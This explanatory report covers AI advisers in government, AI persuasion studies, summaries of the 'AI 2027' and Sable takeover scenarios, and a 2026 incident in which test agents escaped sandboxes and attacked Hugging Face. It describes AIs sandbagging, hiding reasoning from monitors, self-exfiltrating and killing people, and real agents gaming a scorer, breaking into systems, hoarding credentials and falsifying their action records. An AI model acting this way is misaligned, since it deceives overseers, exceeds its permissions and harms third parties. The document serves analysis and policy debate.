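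European law has since moved partly in his direction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it only advised and that the bank decided. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This would be like treating the civil servant's draft as the decision because the minister almost always signs it. But the ruling concerns data protection for individuals, so it would not apply to an AI advising a cabinet on building a dam.

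The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override or stop them and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They also leave much of Green's criticism unanswered, because a person may be able to override a system and still not notice that it is wrong.

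An auditor could test whether officials check an AI's advice by inserting a few mistakes and counting how many they catch. The auditor would correct the mistakes before anyone acted on them. Airport security services test screeners' attention in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless luggage. If officials caught two mistakes in twenty, the government would know that their signatures offered little protection.

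### An adviser that can argue back

Most of these studies used scores or short suggestions. A modern chatbot can also answer objections, which may make it harder to overrule. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 900 people each had a short debate with either a human or a chatbot. When the chatbot was given a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

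*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested what makes chatbots persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and changing its instructions by as much as 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. For a cabinet, the loss of accuracy matters more than the persuasiveness, since a good adviser should be convincing when it is right. If a developer rewarded an AI for persuading ministers, the AI might learn to do so with false claims.

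Humans with professional skills may not do much better. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

None of these studies tested ministers. Changing a stranger's opinion or getting a donation is easier than persuading a finance minister to cut a tax, because she has her own staff and a party that may punish her. She might also recognise a sales pitch sooner than most people. But she would talk to the adviser every week, and it could learn which arguments worked on her, whereas most participants had only one conversation.

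### When the AI acts and humans can object

When an AI is only an adviser, its proposals take effect only if a human approves them. Under the reverse arrangement, the AI's decisions take effect unless a human objects. The difference matters a great deal when humans don't have time to review every case. Suppose an AI assesses 10,000 applications for housing grants a month, and five officials each have 150 hours a month to review them. At 20 minutes per file, they can read 2,250 in total. If the AI only advises, the other 7,750 applicants have to wait. If its decisions take effect after two days unless somebody objects, the AI decides those 7,750 applications without any human having read them.

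The British Parliament has long had such a veto. Ministers make hundreds of regulations each year that become or remain law unless either House objects, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. Most of those regulations were probably harmless, but few members had time to identify the harmful ones.

The Emirati government is moving towards letting AI act. In April 2026 it set a target of shifting half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). Sheikh Mohammed wrote that month that AI was no longer a tool, because it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". But in September, experts in a government training programme stressed that the Cabinet AI Advisor would not replace ministers'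 judgement, as WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) reports. These positions could be compatible if ministers kept the large decisions and left routine ones to AI. Even then, thousands of routine refusals can amount to a policy that no minister chose.

The cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. It is unclear from the announcement whether the AI would only prepare the documents or do more. A decision issued before the ministers had discussed it might be harder to correct than a mistake in a document.

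A veto can still be better when delay is dangerous. Automatic switches cut off a damaged power line in a fraction of a second, and an engineer's approval would come too late. The switches follow a few narrow rules, so engineers can test them thoroughly, and someone can reconnect the line afterwards. An AI that stopped welfare payments would need to consider far more circumstances, and a family might lose its home before anyone reversed a mistake.

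Humans would have even less power if they could only advise. A committee might warn the AI that a plan would flood a village, but the AI could go ahead anyway. No country has adopted this arrangement for its cabinet, and the Albanian court's rule that technology cannot replace a public power would forbid it there.

### Keeping the decision with humans

A minister can judge an AI's advice better if she also has information from other sources. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania, for example, had spoken to the callers directly. A cabinet could get its own facts from a statistics office, inspectors and opponents of the proposal. It could read these before the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation did not determine what the cabinet looked for. The radiologists' example suggests that this would help but not be enough.

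Ministers also need time, which many governments hope AI will save. The Emirati strategy of November 2026 aims to halve the time it takes to develop strategies and carry out operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Ministers would gain control if they used the hours saved to question each proposal, but would lose it if they approved twice as many proposals instead. A cabinet could limit the number of AI-assisted proposals on each agenda and require a longer delay for any decision that would be hard to undo.

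Several advisers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three advisers are each wrong about one proposal in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about one proposal in a thousand. If they rely on the same underlying model and the same approved documents, all three could be wrong about nearly one in ten. The 32 advisers in the Emirati system might therefore provide much less protection than 32 independent advisers would. A government would do better to buy a second system from another company, give it different sources and ask it to argue against the first. It should still keep some human experts, because competing models learn from much of the same text.

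A duty to give reasons can do harm if it applies only to officials who reject the AI's advice. Accepting the advice would then be less work, and the rule would reinforce the kind of fear the Polish clerks had of their supervisors. Albania may still need such a rule as a safeguard against bribery, but a better one would also require reasons for accepting important advice. The AI could draft those reasons too, so a parliamentary committee should be able to question the minister in person, without the AI's help.

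Finally, the government must be able to manage without its adviser. Kristersson could close the chatbot and Kazakhstan could elect another director, but officials who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to replace it. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that Polish endoscopists did without AI before and after they began using it regularly. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. A cabinet could check for a similar loss of skill by holding one meeting in ten without its AI adviser and having the officials who usually supervise the system write the advice.

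## Two scenarios of takeover by force

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, is one of the best-known accounts of a violent AI takeover. It has two endings. In the one called "race", almost everyone dies, but the AI advises governments for more than two years before it kills anyone. The middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, follow an imaginary AI called Sable that breaks the law much sooner.

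Kokotajlo and colleagues present their scenario as their best guess about the future. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident about how their scenario ends than about the events that lead there.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

An imaginary American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to help build the next. A Chinese company, DeepCent, has stolen one of the earlier models and is about two months behind.

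OpenBrain gives its models written rules, including one to be honest. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the company can check honesty only when it can tell whether an answer is true. Otherwise, an answer that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. The fourth model, Agent-4, comes to value research progress and its own influence, and has almost no concern for humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who follows regulations only because he must.

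By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human speed. They reason in long strings of numbers that neither humans nor the older model monitoring Agent-4 can read. Agent-4 does most of its work well, but it secretly sabotages research that might expose it. The older model notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking, which suggests that it had been failing on purpose.

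A whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers, and the researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the other ending, which starts from the same point, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans keep control.

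Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. From this point on, humans approve nearly everything the AI gains:

| Date in the story | What the AI gains | Who agrees to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | More freedom to act, including in lobbying and military research | The committee and OpenBrain |
| December 2027 | Daily conversations with cabinet members, generals and leading members of Congress | OpenBrain and the administration |
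| 2028 | A role in the armed forces, and economic zones where it plans production and few regulations apply | The US government (China does the same with its own AI) |
| 2029 | A single successor to the American and Chinese AIs | Both governments, by treaty |
| Early 2030 | Land where people live | Governments that now depend on it |

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-5 gives better advice than any human, passes favours between politicians and quickly produces reassuring evidence about itself. They avoid claiming that an AI could talk anybody into anything, and think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. By December 2027 it might succeed in a coup, but people could probably still cut off its power. It therefore mostly follows the rules, and breaks them only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it.

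The treaty of 2029 ends an arms race that the AIs had encouraged by warning each country about the other's weapons. The treaty centres on a new AI, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants both nations to flourish but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. Robots now run the factories. Consensus-1 builds around people for a few months, then decides they are in the way. It kills most of them with biological weapons and the survivors with drones. No government can respond, because Consensus-1 already runs the armed forces and most of the victims die within hours.

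In *AI 2027*, politicians keep their formal authority until the last day, but the scenario suggests that December 2027 was probably the last month they had any real chance of control. They give their approvals because they have been lied to, and a court or legislature could reverse those approvals only if somebody exposed the fraud. The people who suspect fraud have no proof, and the public thinks they are cranks.

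### Sable

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the other story, which is set in the near future. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. Before releasing Sable, Galvanic leaves it running overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

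Sable's aims come from training, as Agent-4's do. Galvanic rewarded it for solving problems, and it ended up with strange preferences that only resemble what the company wanted. During the night it works out that it could satisfy those preferences better with more resources and without human supervision. The company's monitors miss this because Sable does not reason in English. It also shapes its work so that further training will not change its aims.

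Galvanic then sells access to Sable, and many businesses use it. Sable uses that access to steal a copy of itself and run it on computers that Galvanic does not control. It steals money and recruits people to help it, some for pay and some because they like or fear it. It also hinders other companies that might build a rival.

Sable cannot yet make itself much more intelligent because it does not know how to build a smarter AI that would share its aims, a problem that Agent-4 solves. To get the computing power it needs, Sable arranges the release of an engineered disease that causes cancer around the world. People turn to AI for treatments, give it more chips, and use robots to replace the workers who have died. Sable eventually finds a way to improve itself and builds machines that need no human help. Humanity dies out as those machines take over the planet.

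Sable uses violence much earlier than Agent-5 does, and it gains most of the public's trust afterwards. Governments that rush to build data centres during the epidemic act lawfully and, given what they know, sensibly. They cannot retaliate because they do not know that anyone has attacked them. A law that denied Sable legal personality would change little, because Sable at first steals what it needs and later acts through human institutions that want its help.

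### What both stories assume

Both AIs need a large lead in capability, mainly over the humans and older models that watch them. Sable's lead comes from new techniques, some of which the video channel AI in Context left out when it retold the story. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without them.

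The copies must also keep a secret. If each of the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of confessing to a human, the probability of at least one confession would be about 95 per cent. The chances would not be independent, though, because copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so perhaps all of them would stay silent or a great many would confess. A confession might not help much anyway. In *AI 2027* the monitor raises the alarm, and even so, six members of the committee decide to take the risk.

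An AI that takes over by force must eventually be able to run industry without people. The strongest objection to any scenario in which it attacks early is that it would soon shut down if it killed everyone who maintained its power stations. Both scenarios account for this. Agent-5 and its successor wait until robots have replaced human workers, and Sable's first attack leaves most of society working. The AI's need for human workers therefore gives people time, and how much depends on how fast a robot economy could grow.

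Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the human economy doubles about every twenty years, while a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. They guess that a robot economy under superintelligent management could double in about a year, and faster with help from human trade. If the robot economy starts at 2 per cent the size of the human economy and doubles every year, it needs more than five and a half years to catch up. If it doubles every three months, it needs about 17 months. Voters could elect a new government in five years, but there might not be an election within 17 months.

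Finally, governments must be slow or divided. In the race ending, whenever someone proposes stopping, the answer is that China will not stop. When China later offers concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain asks why America should stop while it is winning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players faced a hard problem, but they knew there was an attack, whereas real advisers facing a system like Agent-5 would have nothing so obvious to discuss.

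A large enough lead in capability would make the other three assumptions more likely, since a very capable AI would be better at running factories and at deceiving officials. Multiplying the four probabilities together would therefore probably give too low a figure. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true, for example, multiplying would put the chance of all four at about 24 per cent. There may also be other routes to the same result. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A forecaster can be wrong about every move and still be right about who wins, provided that the player is in fact much better and starts with enough pieces.

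### Small armies with local allies

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that an attacker may not need many resources to take over the world. He was replying to people who thought it would require more power than everyone else combined. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes how three men with small forces seized territory from much larger societies.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and had destroyed the Aztec capital by 1521. According to Kokotajlo, local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Many came from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs, and presumably thought they were using Cortés. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, soon after a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet he took many of the strategic ports around the Indian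 Ocean for Portugal, often with local help.

They also tried to make their conquests look lawful. The governor of Cuba had tried to withdraw Cortés's command, so Cortés's men founded a town on the Mexican coast, and its council appointed Cortés captain in the king's name. He later took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner and gave orders through him. Pizarro had a royal contract that made him governor of Peru before he had conquered it, and he crowned a new Inca after killing the old one. Afonso left the king of Hormuz on his throne as a vassal.

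A Spanish charter helped Cortés keep his own men loyal and win support from Spain, though it meant nothing to the Aztecs. Holding their emperor captive helped him control them for a while. An AI that used both a company's contracts and a president's orders would be doing something similar, and its human allies would do the physical work it couldn't.

Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs during the war and had probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did. Kokotajlo answered that disease gave Afonso no such help. That is fair, but Afonso conquered ports rather than an empire. After reading more history, Kokotajlo wrote in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

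A more serious problem is that he chose only conquerors who succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The successful conquerors could also call for ships and soldiers from home, whereas the first rogue AI would have no home country. They wanted subjects to pay tribute and work in mines. The comparison supports the claim that a small force can take control of a large society, but gives much less support to the claim that the force would then kill everyone.

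### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that a very capable AI would also be powerful. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out. Power is the ability to change the world, which also requires things like money, machinery and permission. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They would focus on preventing capability from turning into power, for example by limiting what each system may do and monitoring it.

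They divide technical progress into three stages. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with legal work. Building a better language model is invention, using it in a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading most law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion takes time because firms must change how they work and courts will punish careless mistakes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the point, describing a long causal chain between an increase in AI's capability and its effects on society, which come only when AI is deployed.

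Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk management, makes a related objection. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* repeats his comments to *The Guardian* that a scenario like this one would require many more practical skills from AI, and that the real world has enormous inertia. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025 with the essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The scenario itself contains two replies. OpenBrain's AI improves by doing research inside the company, so it does not have to wait for law firms or hospitals to adopt it. When it does need the outside world, the governments of two frightened countries waive the rules that would have delayed it. The scenario compares this to governments converting car factories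 to make planes and tanks during the Second World War.

That history partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, with the full backing of the American government, but did not reach a bomber an hour until 1944. In the scenario, factories are making a million robots of new kinds each month by the end of 2028, less than a year after the economic zones open. Superintelligent managers might avoid many of Ford's mistakes, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set and for miners to dig up copper.

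Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it major ones. This is a good defence against an AI that is incompetent or misunderstands its instructions, but not against Agent-5, which behaves well in minor jobs in order to get major ones. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor identify where humans could stop the takeover, since every row of the table above is a decision about deployment that somebody could have refused to make.

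### Warnings and rivals

A first attempt at takeover might fail and put people on their guard. If an AI's plan had a 10 per cent chance of success and failure always exposed it, humans would get an average of nine warnings for each takeover. A patient AI would wait for better odds, as Agent-5 does, but companies build many models, and a weaker or less patient one might try first. Nobody has described this year's real break-ins by AI agents as attempts to take over the world, but they have already given some warning of what such systems can do.

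In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that extra time matters "only if humanity uses it to change its course". Governments could, for example, require laboratories that make DNA to check orders for anything dangerous, and could make it harder for an AI to hide on the internet. Either measure would make Sable's plan more difficult, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think such measures would be enough, because they expect a superintelligent AI to find another way.

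In the race ending, the rival AIs make a deal. DeepCent's AI sees what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two want different things, but both would rather share the future than fight over it, so they jointly design Consensus-1 to replace them. Each country swaps its chips gradually while the other inspects. If one side cheated when the exchange was 30 per cent complete, it would face all of its opponent's machines and nearly a third of its own. The arrangement depends on the AIs being able to build a successor that reliably keeps to a treaty, which Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge nobody can do today. Assadi's worry about a hidden back door also applies, since each side would have to trust hardware that the other had helped to design.

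The deal also involves only two AIs, and it might be harder to arrange among several. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. Each additional AI might prefer to warn humans, especially if it is aligned or if humans can offer it more than the plotters can. But a company with a competitor one month behind has even less time to investigate a suspicious model. I expect close competition to make a secret plot harder and a careless release more likely.

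### Shutting down a rogue AI

Even governments that recognised the danger might have no good way to respond. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has already spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. He examines three extreme measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone: destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

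None of them is reliable and all could do catastrophic damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), which summarises the study. Hospitals, water companies and banks depend on the same electronics and networks as the AI. A government would have to inflict that damage on its own citizens without knowing whether a copy of the AI would survive, and probably on incomplete evidence. AI programs strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

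These findings matter more for Sable, which copies itself to hidden machines early on, than for Agent-5. Until the end of 2027, Agent-5 runs in data centres whose owners and locations the government knows, and officials in the story have an emergency shutdown plan that would not require a nuclear explosion. They never use it, because Agent-5 has become their best adviser and nobody gives them proof that it is hostile. A shutdown system is therefore much more useful if officials have agreed in advance what evidence would make them use it and the AI has no part in collecting that evidence.

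### How the forecasts have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. Most of their predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, AI agents had appeared but remained unreliable in practice, as predicted.

The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best model would solve 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence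 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff would move that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. He and his co-authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

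That is a big change to base on one rough estimate, and Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes. Their forecasts had moved in the opposite direction during 2025. They have been better at predicting what AI would be able to do than at predicting the timing, which is probably harder.

The grades also cover only the beginning of the story. The predictions for 2025 included an AI that flattered researchers and lied in a few staged tests, but no AI that secretly worked against its makers. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues will have been right about the speed, but that would not show whether such systems would want power or whether officials would give it to them.

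## The AI break-ins of 2026 and who answered for them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sealed computing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did far less damage than the AIs in the scenarios of full takeover, but this attack actually happened, and investigators could read much of what the agents wrote during it.

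### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

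Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But on 8 July, a stuck agent left a request for help in a service the agents used to install software, and others found it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had used this improvised message board by 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as an organiser and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

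About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on dozens of the company's servers.

Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity on the board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests after a security alert that day. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the agents' credentials and was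 told they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had therefore found the attack and closed at least one way in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

OpenAI could have known much earlier. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages on a message board since 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In July the agents caused an outage, and the managers who dealt with it did not know about the board. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed.

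OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

### Cheating or conflict

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their stolen flags on the first night.

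In July, before these findings came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, but the agents' own notes show that some of them knew they were breaking rules. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Some agents called the attack unethical and left, and some even sabotaged the transfer of private data, but the others continued.

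The evidence better fits agents breaking rules to complete a task than agents in conflict with humans. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in either investigation suggests that they aimed to rule or injure anyone. They would not count as "takeover-seeking" in Carlsmith's sense. OpenAI also found a cause in its own training, which had increasingly rewarded a model for probing the systems around it when that helped it cheat.

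Some of what the agents did would still be useful in a conflict. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and managed it in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Even if the agents were only trying to cheat and not to seize power, collecting access and falsifying records is a more serious problem than cheating, whatever they intended to do with the access.

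The case also shows a limit of proposals to keep AI peaceful through property and trade. Assadi and Barnett hope that an AI with lawful ways to get what it wants will have less reason to take it. These agents were trying to get a pass mark on an impossible task, which money could not have bought. They needed permission to give up, and OpenAI now says it is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

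### Medicare and the other break-ins

OpenAI's review of its old records found an earlier case in Australia. On 19 June, an internal agent researching medical spending there failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

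Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails tabled in Parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first dealt with the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

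Other companies had similar trouble. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after someone set up a test incorrectly. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

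### Who had to answer

Nobody could sue the agents or charge them with a crime, because they are not legal persons. The companies and their executives had to answer for the agents, but few of the responses so far require companies to do anything.

| Response | Whom it binds now | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Australian parliamentary committee's advice | Nobody | Nobody, unless Parliament turns it into law |
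| Australia's planned AI safety law | Nobody until Parliament passes it | A new regulator and the courts |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal courts |
| Senate inquiry | Nobody, without a subpoena | The Senate and federal courts |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nobody directly |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Nobody until Congress passes it | A new federal department and the courts |

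OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused some training of models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In late September, after disclosing that its models had made unexpected contact with US government websites, it announced a wider pause until it was confident in its additional safeguards. These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research. But the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and it has a reason to judge them generously because waiting may help a competitor.

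### Australia looks for a crime

In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee and apologised for the Medicare breach. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that he also supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. A week later the committee, which includes members of both main parties, advised the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models trained in Australia.

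Australian police had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that nobody had formally reported a crime and that the agent had broken no current law. Hacking laws generally require a person who intended to gain access without permission. OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional, and the agent is not a person. If a human contractor had done the same thing, police could have interviewed them.

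On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, including one that officials consider a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an offence that a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Delaware's draft law would presume that an agent intended what it did, but an Australian prosecutor could ignore the agent's intentions and look at what the company had done. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the prosecutor could point out that OpenAI had working monitoring but did not run it on those tests.

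Failing to report an AI incident is not yet an offence in Australia, and the published review does not create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator that could fine companies for reporting late or refusing independent checks. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The regulator could fine a company that does business in Australia, but it would need the company's cooperation to inspect training on computers abroad.

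### Subpoenas, a pledge and a bill

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. In mid-October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News confirmed this with the agency (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A company that ignores a civil subpoena can face a court order, so the subpoenas are among the few responses with legal force today. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws at about the same time.

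Consumer law is poorly suited to dealing with the break-in. It prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, but Hugging Face's complaint is that somebody broke into its servers, regardless of what OpenAI advertised. The FTC has asked for marketing material as well as records of safety incidents, so it may be considering whether the companies exaggerated how safe their products were. A case on those grounds would punish a company for what it told the public, and the break-in itself would have to be addressed under another law.

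The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against treating AI systems as if they were people. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports his view that when a tool does what someone tells it to, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He is right that the law should focus on the humans, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the law of defective products may be a better guide than his analogy. Someone injured by a chainsaw that starts by itself can sue the manufacturer without showing that anyone switched it on.

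In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot fine a company or order it to stop training. Hawley's party will also lose control of the Senate's committees in January.

On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. They promised to set up safety systems, with internal controls and outside auditors, against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. They also agreed to call AI "superintelligence", the term President Trump prefers. The accord is voluntary, and it gives no court or agency the power to punish a company that breaks it. The FTC may still be able to act against such a company, because it has long treated a broken public promise as a deceptive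 practice. That would work only if the promise were specific enough to prove that the company broke it, which gives a careful company a reason to promise in general terms.

The most demanding response is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced it on 3 September and presented its contents on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution, or a "corporate death penalty", for companies.

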